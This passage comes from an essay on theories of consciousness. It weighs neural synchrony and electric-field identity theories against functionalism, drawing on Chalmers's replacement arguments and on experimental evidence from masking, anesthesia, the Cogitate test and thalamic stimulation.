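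Greenwood and Ward (2024), in *Attentional selection and communication through coherence*, describe a more realistic program. It models two visual areas with 40 Hz rhythms, each of which also receives a 10 Hz rhythm from the thalamus. They measured how much more strongly the second area responded than the first when a signal arrived. In an example with no lag between the two 40 Hz rhythms, the difference was 24.5 units when the 10 Hz inputs were in phase and 15.35 when they were half a cycle apart. Another team had found a similar effect in a model that simulated individual spikes. Greenwood and Ward replaced the spikes with equations for the average activity of each area, and phase still affected the response.

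Ward thinks the physical basis of experience is a field, so he presumably wouldn't consider either program conscious. But the models support the functionalist's narrower point that phase can select messages in a system where the oscillations are only numbers.

It is uncertain whether the brain works this way. According to *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization*, gamma influences in the visual system are stronger from lower areas to higher ones, while beta influences are stronger in the opposite direction, which suggests that the rhythms have different jobs. But Greenwood and Ward warn that the hypothesis may reverse cause and effect. If one area sends rhythmic signals to another, recordings from the two areas can be coherent even if the coherence doesn't help the signals get through. In the visual cortex of monkeys, the strength and coherence of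 gamma rhythms also vary with the contrast and size of the image. Besosa, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* that a rhythm so dependent on local conditions can't also be a channel that the brain adjusts freely to route messages.

Functionalists can accept either result. If the phase of neural oscillations determines which messages get through, a program can select messages too. If coherence is a by-product of the brain's wiring, a program that leaves it out loses no function. An identity theorist could still say that the by-product is the experience, but then experience would play no part in what the brain does.

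### Metronomes, circuits and neurons

Several metronomes on a light board that can roll from side to side will often fall into step, because each swing pushes the board slightly and the board pushes the other metronomes. A model by the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto describes this kind of process. For two oscillators that influence each other equally, the phase difference δ changes at the rate

dδ/dt = Δω − K sin δ

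where Δω is the difference between their natural frequencies, expressed as an angle per second, and K is the strength of their influence on each other. The phase difference stops changing when sin δ equals Δω/K, which is possible only if K is at least as large as Δω. Suppose the oscillators would run at 41 and 39 Hz on their own, and K is twice Δω. Then sin δ is 0.5, so both settle at 40 Hz with the faster one 30 degrees ahead. Their phase-locking value is 1.

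The equation approximately describes many metronomes, electronic circuits and neurons when they influence one another only weakly, and no term in it refers to what they are made of. Rhythms appealed to identity theorists partly because an octopus could share them with a human, but metronomes can share them too. Someone who identifies experience with synchrony alone must therefore either accept that metronomes in step have some experience or add a condition, as with oscillator chips. If the condition is that synchrony must do a certain job, such as selecting messages, the theory becomes a form of functionalism. If the condition is that the oscillators must be neurons, synchrony no longer explains why brains are conscious and metronomes aren't, and the theorist has to say what neurons add.

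Field theories are less exposed to this objection, because metronomes in step don't produce the brain's electric field. But things other than brains could produce the same field patterns. Pockett's theory implies that the experience of hearing a click is a certain spatial pattern in the field. Enough electrodes in a tank of salt water could in principle produce that pattern, and the theory implies that the tank would then contain the experience. Pockett could accept this, but it is at least as strange as a conscious computer.

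### Fading qualia

Functionalists also have a direct argument that a chip could have experiences. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that two systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. A description of a system's functional organization lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. It must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. Chalmers thinks that describing a brain at the level of individual neurons is probably enough.

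Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. In his fading qualia argument, Chalmers assumes the opposite of his conclusion and tries to show that this assumption has an implausible consequence.

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a conscious person, with the same functional organization, experiences nothing.
2. A series of small steps leads from the person to the copy. At each step, a chip replaces one neuron and responds to every input as the neuron would have, so the functional organization never changes.
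3. Somewhere in the series experience disappears, either suddenly or gradually.
4. It doesn't disappear suddenly, because then a single neuron, or even a few molecules, could make the difference between rich experience and none. No known law of nature contains such a jump.
5. If it disappears gradually, someone in the middle of the series has only faint experiences but says and believes that they are vivid.
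6. A rational person whose mind is working normally can't be so wrong about what she is experiencing.
7. The silicon copy is therefore conscious after all.

Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe admires the bright red uniforms but sees only pale pink, and he complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge.

Experience does fade in ordinary life, for instance when people fall asleep, but their abilities and beliefs change with it. People can also be badly wrong about their experience, as when some blind patients insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's brain does everything the original brain did.

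In the philosopher John Searle's version of the replacement, the patient realizes she is going blind and tries to say so, but hears her own voice report a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the system could correspond to this realization. The remaining neurons behave exactly as they would have before the operation, and Searle doesn't think the chips have beliefs of their own.

The argument applies to more than silicon. Tiny people could replace the neurons one by one, and then a single person could take over their tasks by keeping a written record of each neuron's state. Chalmers accepts that this system would probably be conscious too, although its experiences would not be that person's. Anyone who finds this incredible has a reason to doubt one of his premises. Chalmers replies that it is equally hard to see why 100 billion neurons should be conscious.

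### Dancing qualia

Even if the copy is conscious, it might see blue where the original person sees red. The fading qualia argument doesn't exclude this, because the people in the middle of the series could have experiences as vivid as they say. Chalmers therefore offers another argument, in which chips replace a tenth of the brain at a time. Ten unnoticeable changes can't turn red into blue, so at least one replacement must make a difference large enough to notice.

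A surgeon now installs a silicon version of that tenth of the brain beside the original neurons, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of the brain. If the silicon circuit produces a different color experience, flipping the switch makes a red apple look blue, and flipping it back makes the apple look red again. But the neurons and the silicon circuit send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the person notices nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case.

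He has since changed his mind and, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), now considers the fading version the stronger of the two arguments.

The switch also works only if the silicon circuit runs at the same speed as the neurons, so the argument doesn't directly cover a brain simulated at a hundredth of its normal speed. Chalmers replies that one could run the test on a faster version of the same system. That would leave open only the possibility that speed by itself changes experience, which he thinks would be arbitrary. A theorist who thinks 40 Hz is essential would disagree.

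### An idle field and an active field

Replacing a neuron with a chip that communicates through wires removes a source of the brain's electromagnetic field, because the chip doesn't produce the neuron's membrane currents. If the sources were all equal and in phase, replacing half of them would halve the field. Whether this affects behavior depends on whether the field influences neurons.

If the field has no influence, the chips don't need to account for it. The person will still say that the apple looks red when the field is gone, because the field was never one of the causes of her words. In a normal brain, a field without influence would still accompany reports of experience, since the same neurons produce both. But no report could show that the experience belonged to the field and not to the neurons. Pockett's later theory avoids this difficulty by letting the field act on the neurons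 that generate it.

If the field influences neurons, as McFadden holds, a chip that copied only a neuron's response to its synapses would behave differently from the neuron. Chalmers's argument can allow for this. He says that if glial cells, which are brain cells other than neurons, turn out to play a significant part, they belong to the functional organization and the surgeon must replace them too. The same reasoning applies to the field's effects. As long as some neurons remain, the chips have to detect the real field and produce currents that maintain it. Once chips have replaced every neuron, the system no longer needs a real field, because each chip could instead receive a number for the voltage that the field would have added.

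An engineer could make this last change gradually. Suppose the field adds 0.5 millivolts to the voltage of one artificial cell. As the engineer turns down the chips' currents, the real field might supply 0.3 millivolts and the calculation 0.2, then 0.1 and 0.4, and finally 0 and 0.5. The total never changes, so every chip behaves as it did before, and the person keeps describing bright colors. But if experience is the field, it has faded to nothing. A theory with an active field therefore still implies that there could be someone like Joe.

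The calculation would be large but not impossible. McFadden estimates that a single neuron's field affects at most about 200 others, so 86 billion neurons would make about 17 trillion contributions at each step of the simulation. The fields of synchronized groups reach farther, but a program could treat a distant group as a single source.

### How field theorists can answer

McFadden could say that behavior would change unless the chips restored a physical field. If only a field can integrate information, as he claims, a system that merely exchanged numbers might fail at tasks that require conscious thought. It would then have a different functional organization, and Chalmers's argument wouldn't apply to it. Mogensen points out that Chalmers's principle implies that a silicon copy with the brain's organization would be conscious, but not that such a copy is possible.

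This answer works against chips that leave out the field's effects. For it to work against chips that calculate those effects, McFadden would have to show that no digital computer can calculate them accurately enough. Campero and colleagues mention the mathematical result that some differential equations have solutions no digital computer can calculate, but nobody has shown that the brain relies on such equations. The usual formula for the potential of many sources is an ordinary sum.

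An identity theorist could instead accept that experience fades while behavior stays the same. If someone gradually replaced the water in a glass with a different liquid that looked and tasted the same, the glass would eventually contain no water. Likewise, if experience is a field, then turning down the field turns down the experience, whatever the person says. An identity claim can be true even if it has odd consequences, and Chalmers presents his argument as a case for what is plausible, not as a proof. But Joe's case is odd in a way that the water's is not, because Joe is convinced that his experience is vivid.

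That conviction depends on the further assumption that function determines what Joe believes as well as what he says. A field theorist can reject that assumption. If conscious thoughts are patterns in the field, as McFadden claims, Joe's thoughts change as the field weakens. Chalmers told Searle that nothing in the system could correspond to a new belief, but the field is part of the physical system and has changed. However, Joe's new thoughts would not affect his words, and he would go on describing bright colors. This is especially awkward for McFadden, who defines consciousness partly by its power to produce reports.

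The philosopher Ned Block questions the claim that Joe's mind is working normally. Mogensen reports that Block thinks Joe's introspection, his means of knowing his own experience, is failing completely. If "working normally" just means having the right functional organization, Chalmers has assumed what he set out to prove. Mogensen agrees that this part of the argument needs a firmer basis, though he wouldn't be surprised if someone found one.

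Mogensen's own answer is that experience might neither fade nor suddenly disappear. Suppose each experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that only brain activity can be conscious. The pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it becomes less and less clear whether the thing that has the pattern still counts as a brain. There is then no fact about whether Joe has his original vivid experience or none at all, much as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

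This answer suits someone who identifies experience with synchrony among neurons, because the chips would keep the rhythm going and only its material would change. It suits a field theorist less well, because when the engineer turns down the chips' currents, the field weakens by a definite amount, and the field theorist has to explain why the experience doesn't become fainter too.

### The demand for a causal role

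Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, ask anyone who thinks consciousness requires a particular substrate to explain what that substrate contributes. They accept that a simulation is not automatically conscious. Their view, intrinsic computational functionalism, is that consciousness depends on a computation the system carries out through its own causal organization. It isn't enough that an observer can interpret the system as performing that computation. They test for the computation by changing the system's internal parts as well as its inputs and observing the effects.

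Their example is a system with two binary variables, x and y. At each step, x takes the old value of y. If the input is 0, y takes the old value of x, and if the input is 1, y takes the opposite. The output is x. If x starts at 0, y starts at 1 and the input stays at 0, the output is 0, 1, 0, 1. Setting y to 0 at the start changes the output to 0, 0, 0, 0. A computer with a memory cell for each variable has the same organization as the system, so it will respond to this change in the same way. A table that lists the right output for every series of inputs lacks that organization, because it contains no y to change.

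Kanai and Ma show that if consciousness depends only on organization of this kind, then a machine with the same organization as a brain has the same conscious properties. They admit that this follows almost directly from their definitions. They don't claim that ordinary computers already have a brain's organization, and they leave open which level of detail matters. Their main contribution is to shift the burden of proof to anyone who considers a substrate necessary, who they write "must identify the consciousness-relevant causal role of the substrate". They allow that an electromagnetic field might have such a role, in which case a digital computer that couldn't fill it would not be conscious.

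McFadden can meet this demand for a causal role, because in his theory the field influences which neurons fire. But a functionalist can then ask why a program that calculates the field couldn't play the same role. An identity theorist could instead refuse the demand, because it assumes that a property matters to experience only through its effects, whereas identity theorists hold that its intrinsic nature matters. That position is consistent, but it has little support besides Smart's argument from simplicity, and identifying experience with a field is no simpler than identifying it with the organization to which the field contributes.

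## Does synchrony rise and fall with experience?

If an experience is a synchronized rhythm, the rhythm must be present whenever someone has the experience and absent whenever nobody does, so one well-established exception in either direction would refute the identity claim. Synchrony could still be a useful sign of experience despite exceptions, just as fever is a useful sign of infection although some infections cause no fever. The best evidence that synchrony helps produce experience comes from changing the rhythm and seeing whether the experience changes too.

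### Seen and unseen stimuli

Eugenio Rodriguez and colleagues published one of the best-known human experiments on synchrony in 1999. They showed people black-and-white pictures that look like faces when upright and like meaningless blotches when upside down. *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?* reports that signals from electrodes far apart on the scalp synchronized at about 40 Hz some 200 milliseconds after an upright picture appeared, but not after an inverted one. The signals then fell out of phase and synchronized again when the person responded.

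Turning a picture upside down doesn't change its brightness or contrast, so these can't explain the difference. But people who see blotches are also having an experience, so the experiment links synchrony more to recognizing a face than to having an experience. The second burst suggests that synchrony also accompanies actions.

Melloni, Molina and colleagues, in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception* (2007), compared words people saw with words their brains processed unseen. They flashed a word for 33 milliseconds between two patterned masks, and changed the brightness of the masks to make the word visible or invisible. Fifteen people then judged whether a second word was the same as the first. They were right 94.5 percent of the time when the first word was visible and 52.2 percent, no better than guessing, when it was invisible. The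 invisible words still had an effect, because in a separate test 20 people classified a word 15 milliseconds faster if an invisible word from the same category came before it.

Visible and invisible words raised gamma power by similar amounts. But 80 to 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, average phase-locking at 50 to 57 Hz across all 2,016 pairs of electrodes was stronger for visible words. Current spreading from a single source probably doesn't explain this, because the phase differences didn't cluster around zero and the locking was more common between distant electrodes than between close ones.

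The statistical support is fairly weak. Melloni and colleagues searched their recordings for times and frequencies at which the two conditions differed, then made the final comparison on the same recordings. Even with that advantage, the probability of getting such a difference by chance was 0.044, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The synchrony also lasted only about 100 milliseconds, while other differences between seen and unseen words continued for longer. Melloni and colleagues suggest that synchrony triggers the later events, and leave open whether it is the correlate of experience or only the start of a process leading to it.

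Electrodes inside the brain gave a different result. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded from 176 sites in ten patients with epilepsy. They flashed words for 29 milliseconds and made some visible by leaving out the second mask. At first, both visible and masked words raised power in the high gamma band (50 to 100 Hz). The increase soon faded for masked words but grew and lasted for visible ones. Synchrony between sites increased only for visible words, and in the beta band (13 to 30 Hz) rather than the high gamma band.

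| Experiment | Electrodes | Frequency of the synchrony | Time after the picture or word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | On the scalp | About 40 Hz | About 200 milliseconds |
| Melloni and colleagues | On the scalp | 50 to 57 Hz | 80 to 130 milliseconds |
| Gaillard and colleagues | Inside the brain | 13 to 30 Hz | 300 to 500 milliseconds |

All three experiments found more long-distance synchrony when people recognized or saw something, but its frequency and timing differed between experiments. The beta result makes physical sense, because the same delay between two areas shifts the phase of a slower rhythm less, so distant areas can synchronize more easily at lower frequencies. Anyone who identifies seeing a word with long-distance gamma synchrony has to explain why Gaillard's patients saw words without it. Averaging over a band as wide as 50 to 100 Hz may have hidden a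 narrower effect.

Gaillard and colleagues counted 1,283 pairs of electrodes as separate observations, although all of them came from ten people, so their result is less certain than its very small p-value suggests. They also rarely had electrodes in both the front and back of the same patient's brain. The finding still helps separate synchrony theories from field theories, because local beta oscillations became weaker while becoming more synchronized.

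Changing a mask changes the stimulus as well as the experience. Binocular rivalry avoids this problem because the two pictures stay the same while experience alternates between them. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*, a review, describes an experiment in which gamma synchrony in a cat's visual cortex followed the picture the cat perceived. In *Rhythms of Consciousness*, a study of rivalry in people, Ward and his co-authors propose that the contents of consciousness depend on which groups of neurons belong to a large gamma-synchronous ensemble. The ensemble would form and dissolve at the pace of a slower theta rhythm, with one new experience per cycle. They point out that people who have just noticed one item often miss a second, especially when it follows about 225 milliseconds later, which is one cycle at 4.4 Hz. However, this could be a limit on attention or memory rather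 than on experience.

People feel some weak touches and miss others, so researchers can also compare the two cases without changing the stimulus. *Dynamic large-scale network synchronization from perception to action* reports stronger synchrony for touches that people felt. For missed touches, gamma synchrony fell below its level before the touch. These results fit the idea that synchrony helps a stimulus become conscious, but the researchers note that the drop might instead reflect an unconscious signal to withhold a response.

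### Eye movements, images and tasks

Some of the gamma activity in scalp recordings doesn't come from the brain. People's eyes make tiny jumps even when they try to hold their gaze still, and with each jump the eye muscles produce a brief electrical spike. The spike contains a wide range of frequencies, including gamma, and reaches many electrodes at once. The jumps become rarer just after a picture appears and more frequent again about 200 to 300 milliseconds later, so averaging over many trials produces what looks like a burst of gamma from the brain.

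In 2008 Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues showed that these eye movements accounted for a gamma response that many EEG researchers had attributed to perception. When they kept only the trials without eye movements at the relevant time, the response disappeared. Eye movements could also explain the 40 Hz synchrony that Rodriguez and colleagues reported, because it occurred at about the right time and a muscle spike that reaches several electrodes can look like synchrony between them. They are less likely to explain the synchrony that Melloni and colleagues found, because it came earlier and without a difference in gamma power. Gaillard and colleagues largely avoided the problem by comparing neighboring electrodes inside the brain.

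Genuine gamma rhythms also depend heavily on what people are looking at. Hermes (2015) reports strong gamma coherence between sites in human visual cortex when people looked at gratings of regular stripes, but not when they looked at visual noise. People can see noise, so the visual cortex doesn't seem to need this rhythm for every visual experience. Nicolas Brunet and colleagues had objected that a rhythm too weak to stand out in the power spectrum might still show up in the coherence between sites or in the timing of spikes. Hermes's result addresses coherence but not spike timing.

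Gamma may also reflect what people do with a stimulus after seeing it. Pitts, Padwal and colleagues (2014), in *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness*, showed 32 people a grid of short lines with a ring of red disks around it. Sometimes the lines formed a square. The display stayed the same throughout, but the task changed.

| Phase | Task | Who noticed the squares | Gamma response to the squares |
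|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look for dim disks | 16 of the 32 people | Not detectable |
| 2 | Look for dim disks | Everyone, after questions about shapes | Not detectable |
| 3 | Look for diamonds among the lines | Everyone | Clear, at 30 to 40 Hz |

Sixteen people became aware of the squares between phases 1 and 2, and their gamma response did not change. A gamma response appeared only in phase 3, when the shapes mattered to the task. But the squares may have felt less vivid when they were irrelevant, or the scalp electrodes may have missed a small gamma rhythm. Pitts and colleagues also measured the strength of gamma, not its synchrony, so they didn't directly contradict Melloni and colleagues. However, people in the experiment with masked words always needed the first word for their task, so that experiment couldn't separate seeing a word from preparing to use it.

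### Synchrony in unconscious brains

Some anesthetics increase synchrony, but unconscious brains should have little of it if synchrony is sufficient for experience. In *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022) found that several anesthetics synchronized these neurons over large distances in the mouse cortex, though not in a regular rhythm. No other type of cortical cell became consistently synchronized.

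Alexandra Bardon, Miller and colleagues (2025) found that slow rhythms became more synchronized in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys given ketamine or dexmedetomidine, anesthetics that act on different molecules. Both drugs increased phase-locking within each hemisphere and between the two hemispheres, as Bardon (2024) had reported in *Convergent Effects of Different Anesthetics on Changes in Phase Alignment*. According to the Picower Institute, the phase difference grew between the upper and lower parts of the prefrontal cortex within a hemisphere and shrank between the two hemispheres.

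Distance may explain the shift within a hemisphere. Across a single electrode array, 2.5 millimeters wide, the slow waves shifted by 20 to 30 degrees. If the shift grows steadily with distance, it reaches 160 to 240 degrees, roughly half a cycle, over the 20 millimeters between the upper and lower regions. A wave traveling across the cortex would produce this kind of shift.

Miller thinks this misalignment stops nearby groups of neurons from sharing information. In the simple program for selecting messages, for example, a shift of half a cycle blocks signals completely. But by the same rule, the better-aligned hemispheres should have communicated more easily. Miller replies that the hemispheres are usually not well aligned in an awake animal, so both changes depart from normal. The pattern of phase shifts might help anesthetists recognize unconsciousness, but it doesn't support the idea that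 more synchrony, or closer alignment, means more experience.

An animal that no longer responds may also still be having experiences. People often report vivid dreams after ketamine, and some do after dexmedetomidine. *Substance specific EEG patterns in mice undergoing slow anesthesia induction* found that beta and gamma power stayed high throughout ketamine anesthesia. The high gamma power is evidence against the 40 Hz hypothesis only if the mice were unconscious, and they may have been dreaming.

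Other anesthetics provide clearer evidence. *Neural signatures of α2-Adrenergic agonist-induced unconsciousness and awakening by antagonist* describes earlier recordings in which, as propofol took effect, fast rhythms from high beta to gamma were highly coherent within regions but not between them. Local synchrony therefore doesn't seem to be enough for experience, though long-distance synchrony might be. In mice under isoflurane, a flash of light still resets the gamma rhythm, while Llinás and Ribary found such a reset in people who were awake but not in people who were dreaming. The reset is therefore not a reliable mark of experience.

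Long-distance synchrony between the thalamus and cortex can also increase under an anesthetic. In *Comparative electrophysiological study of neuroactive steroid-induced hypnosis in mice*, two steroid drugs strengthened this phase-locking in the low gamma band. This poses a problem for Llinás, who ties experience to resonance between the two structures at about 40 Hz. He could reply that experience requires the specific and nonspecific loops to coincide, which a single phase-locking value doesn't show. Both drugs also weakened synchrony between areas of cortex at several lower frequencies, so they may have disrupted something else that experience needs.

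Deep sleep is another difficult case for the 40 Hz hypothesis, because electrodes inside the cortex have recorded synchronized fast rhythms during slow-wave sleep. But people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams. To show that these rhythms occur without experience, researchers would have to record them, wake the sleeper at once and ask what she had been experiencing.

Absence seizures, in which the thalamus and cortex oscillate together at about 3 Hz, count against the idea that any strong synchrony between them is sufficient for experience, but not against a theory that requires 40 Hz. In *Neural correlates of consciousness*, Koch, Massimini and colleagues write that some proposed markers of consciousness "have proved illusory". They prefer measures that combine integration with differentiation, roughly the variety of states brain activity can take, which is low during a seizure.

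### The Cogitate test

An experience of a face can last as long as the face is in view, so a rhythm identical with that experience must last that long. The Cogitate Consortium tested a prediction of this kind while comparing integrated information theory and global workspace theory. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and what would count as failure. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the results from 256 people, who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The consortium used magnetoencephalography with 102 people, electrodes inside the brain with 34 patients, and functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow, with the other 120.

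Integrated information theorists predicted gamma synchrony between early visual areas, V1 and V2, and areas that respond selectively to faces or objects. They expected it to last as long as the picture was shown. Workspace theorists predicted brief gamma or beta synchrony between the selective areas and the prefrontal cortex, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared.

The consortium measured synchrony with pairwise phase consistency, which avoids the phase-locking value's upward bias when there are few trials. It compares the phase differences on every pair of trials and averages the cosines of the angles between them. For N trials it equals

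PPC = (N × PLV² − 1)/(N − 1)

For unrelated signals, the square of the phase-locking value averages 1/N, where N is the number of trials, so the new measure averages zero. For example, if four trials give a phase-locking value of 0.5, the new measure is zero.

Neither prediction succeeded on this measure. In patients with electrodes, the selective areas did synchronize with V1 and V2, but for less than 0.75 seconds and only at 2 to 25 Hz. The brain's immediate response to the picture explained most of this synchrony. That response reaches both areas with fixed delays, so it can create a stable phase difference between them even if they don't interact. The consortium found no synchrony between the selective areas and the prefrontal cortex in the predicted period. Magnetoencephalography also showed only early synchrony at low frequencies.

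The researchers then tried another measure, which tracks whether two signals grow and shrink together, regardless of phase. It showed gamma-band connections between the selective areas and the prefrontal cortex at the time workspace theorists had predicted. Connections linking V1 and V2 to the areas selective for objects were again brief. This analysis was exploratory, so it carries less weight than the planned one.

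In the visual areas, high-frequency power, which largely reflects the firing of nearby neurons, did stay elevated for as long as the picture was shown. This happened at 25 of 657 electrode sites in the back of the brain. The duration of an experience may therefore depend more on continued firing at a few sites than on synchrony between distant areas.

Ferrante and colleagues call the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, but they accept that the recordings may have failed to detect it. Only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Evidence that gamma synchrony was absent in these patients ranged from almost none to moderate, with the data between 1.15 and 4.9 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Defenders of the theory could also keep its mathematical core and change their view of how the brain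 implements it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data.

The result doesn't refute every theory that gives synchrony a role. Ferrante and colleagues point out that synchrony theory doesn't make the same prediction about these particular areas. Crick and Koch's 2003 framework is also compatible with the result, because it allows a winning coalition of neurons to persist without synchrony. But an identity theorist has to say where in the brain synchrony lasted for the full 1.5 seconds that people saw a face.

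A related test in animals may help to answer this, because researchers can record from many individual neurons. In February 2026, before reporting any results, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which sets out methods for comparing the two theories in monkeys and mice.

### Stimulating the thalamus

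Stimulation experiments provide the best evidence that thalamocortical loops are part of a mechanism of consciousness. In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) kept two macaques under stable anesthesia and passed current through the central lateral nucleus, one of the intralaminar nuclei, which form part of Llinás's nonspecific loop. When the stimulation worked, the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked, reached and reacted more strongly to a pinch. These signs of arousal faded when the current stopped.

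Redinbaugh and colleagues scored the monkeys' arousal and counted a score of 3 or more as a success. Stimulation at 50 Hz succeeded in 55 of 226 attempts. The average score was 4.7 in those attempts and 0.8 in the others. It worked best when the electrodes were near the center of the nucleus. Where stimulation worked, no other frequency reliably roused the monkeys. In awake monkeys, some neurons in this nucleus fire 40 to 50 times a second, so the current may have imitated their normal activity.

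Anesthesia had increased coherence in the delta band within and between the recorded frontal and parietal areas, and reduced it in the alpha and low gamma bands. Successful stimulation partly reversed these changes. But it also made neurons in the deep layers of the parietal area fire more, and this may have roused the monkeys whether or not the firing was rhythmic. Delivering irregular pulses at the same average rate could test this. If they worked equally well, the 50 Hz rhythm would not be essential.

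Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues (2022), in *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, also roused anesthetized monkeys by stimulating the central thalamus. Stimulation can also have the opposite effect. The review *Thalamus and consciousness* describes an experiment in which stimulating the central lateral nucleus of an awake monkey at certain frequencies caused lapses resembling absence seizures. In another, high-frequency stimulation increased arousal and low-frequency stimulation made the animals stop what they were doing. Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, stimulated the same nucleus in macaques to reduce consciousness. The thalamus's effect on the rest of the brain therefore seems to depend on the frequency of its activity as well as the amount.

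These experiments mostly measure arousal, and an animal can be awake without much experience. The same problem affects the evidence that animals can be awake without most of the thalamus. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* describes cats that lost the whole thalamus except the lateral geniculate bodies, which relay signals from the eyes. They were awake and moving within one to three days, although a normal waking EEG did not return for ten days. If these cats had a full range of experiences, most thalamocortical loops are unnecessary for experience. But patients in a vegetative state also open their eyes, so being awake and moving doesn't show that the cats had those experiences. Ward could add that the remaining part of the thalamus might support some visual experience.

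### Recordings from the human thalamus

People can report what they see, so recordings from patients bear more directly on experience. Zepeng Fang, Mingsha Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Science*) recorded from patients who had electrodes in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex for medical reasons. The patients looked at faint gratings that they sometimes saw and sometimes missed. They had to wait before they could prepare a response, so preparing to move could not easily explain the difference between seen and missed trials.

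Activity in the intralaminar and medial nuclei of the thalamus differed between seen and missed gratings earlier and more strongly than activity in the prefrontal cortex did. Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified* reports that activity in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex also synchronized when conscious perception began. Fang and colleagues found that the phase of a slow theta rhythm in these nuclei drove the synchrony. That rhythm is closer to the rate that Ward and colleagues proposed for new experiences than to Llinás's 40 Hz.

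In *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), some of whom took part in the research, call these nuclei the true "gatekeepers" of conscious perception. This is a claim about a mechanism, since a gate can let something into consciousness without being conscious itself, and it is stronger than the recordings justify. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness* points out that doctors chose where to place the electrodes, so the researchers may have missed important regions, and that the cortex could still contribute a great deal.

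Other recordings also indicate that the thalamus is involved. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* describes an electrical response in the thalamus that distinguished seen from unseen stimuli in seven patients. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* reports that individual thalamic neurons behave differently when people feel a touch than when they miss it.

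*Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex* reports that, in six patients, the phase of slow rhythms in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex before a stimulus appeared predicted how well the patients would detect it. A rhythm that comes before an experience and makes it more likely can be part of the mechanism that produces the experience, but it can't be the experience itself.

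### Which claims survive

Gamma synchrony is not a dependable sign of experience, because it varies with the image, the task, the drug and the distance between electrodes. Local gamma synchrony occurs under propofol, so an identity theorist might require synchrony over long distances. But Gaillard's patients saw words without a detectable increase in long-distance gamma synchrony, and the steroid drugs strengthened it between the thalamus and cortex in mice. A more specific gamma pattern might avoid these exceptions, but nobody has identified one. The claim that gamma helps bring some stimuli into consciousness is more plausible than the identity claim, and the experiments on masked words and binocular rivalry give it some support.

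Slower rhythms are more useful as signs, especially of unconsciousness. Delta activity increases under several anesthetics, but in *Substance specific EEG patterns* it didn't increase in mice given sevoflurane or propofol. Beta synchrony for seen words and theta phase in the thalamus also make it plausible that slower rhythms help produce experience. But slow synchrony also increases when consciousness is lost, so it can't be sufficient for experience in general.

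The evidence for being part of a mechanism is strongest for thalamocortical loops, at least for arousal, because stimulating them can rouse an anesthetized monkey. None of this evidence shows that their resonance is the experience itself. For both loops and rhythms, researchers still need to shift the phase of one brain area relative to another in an awake person, keep the neurons' firing rates the same, and test whether anything looks or feels different to that person.

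## Does the brain's electric field influence its neurons?

McFadden's theory requires the brain's electric field to push neurons toward or away from firing. Any other field theory also needs the field to influence neurons if experience is to affect what people say about it. There is now good evidence that fields as weak as the brain's own change the timing of spikes in slices of brain tissue. The evidence from living brains is weaker. For decades, most neuroscientists thought two experiments from the 1950s had settled the question.

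### Gold foil and mica plates

Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, thought that when someone sees a shape, electric currents with the same structure flow through the visual cortex. In the mechanism Stadler (1981) describes in *Feldtheorie heute*, excited cells differ in voltage from resting ones, so a weak direct current flows between them through the tissue. The neurons do little more than supply the energy. The current also raises the tissue's resistance, which diverts the currents of whatever the person looks at next. Köhler used this to explain figural after-effects, in which staring at one figure makes a later figure in the same place look displaced or distorted.

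In 1949 Köhler and Richard Held recorded direct currents from the scalps of people watching a moving object, and the current changed direction as the object moved back and forth. But according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Wolfgang Köhler* (2002), he never proved that such currents play the key role in perception.

In 1951, Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes tried to disrupt the electric currents Köhler had proposed. They put strips of gold foil and gold pins in the visual cortex of monkeys, reasoning that the metal would short-circuit any current and so distort what the animals saw. Hunt and MacIver (2026) report in *A historical review of ephaptic field research* that the monkeys' vision was not disrupted. Lashley and his colleagues concluded that such currents were "not an important factor in cerebral integration".

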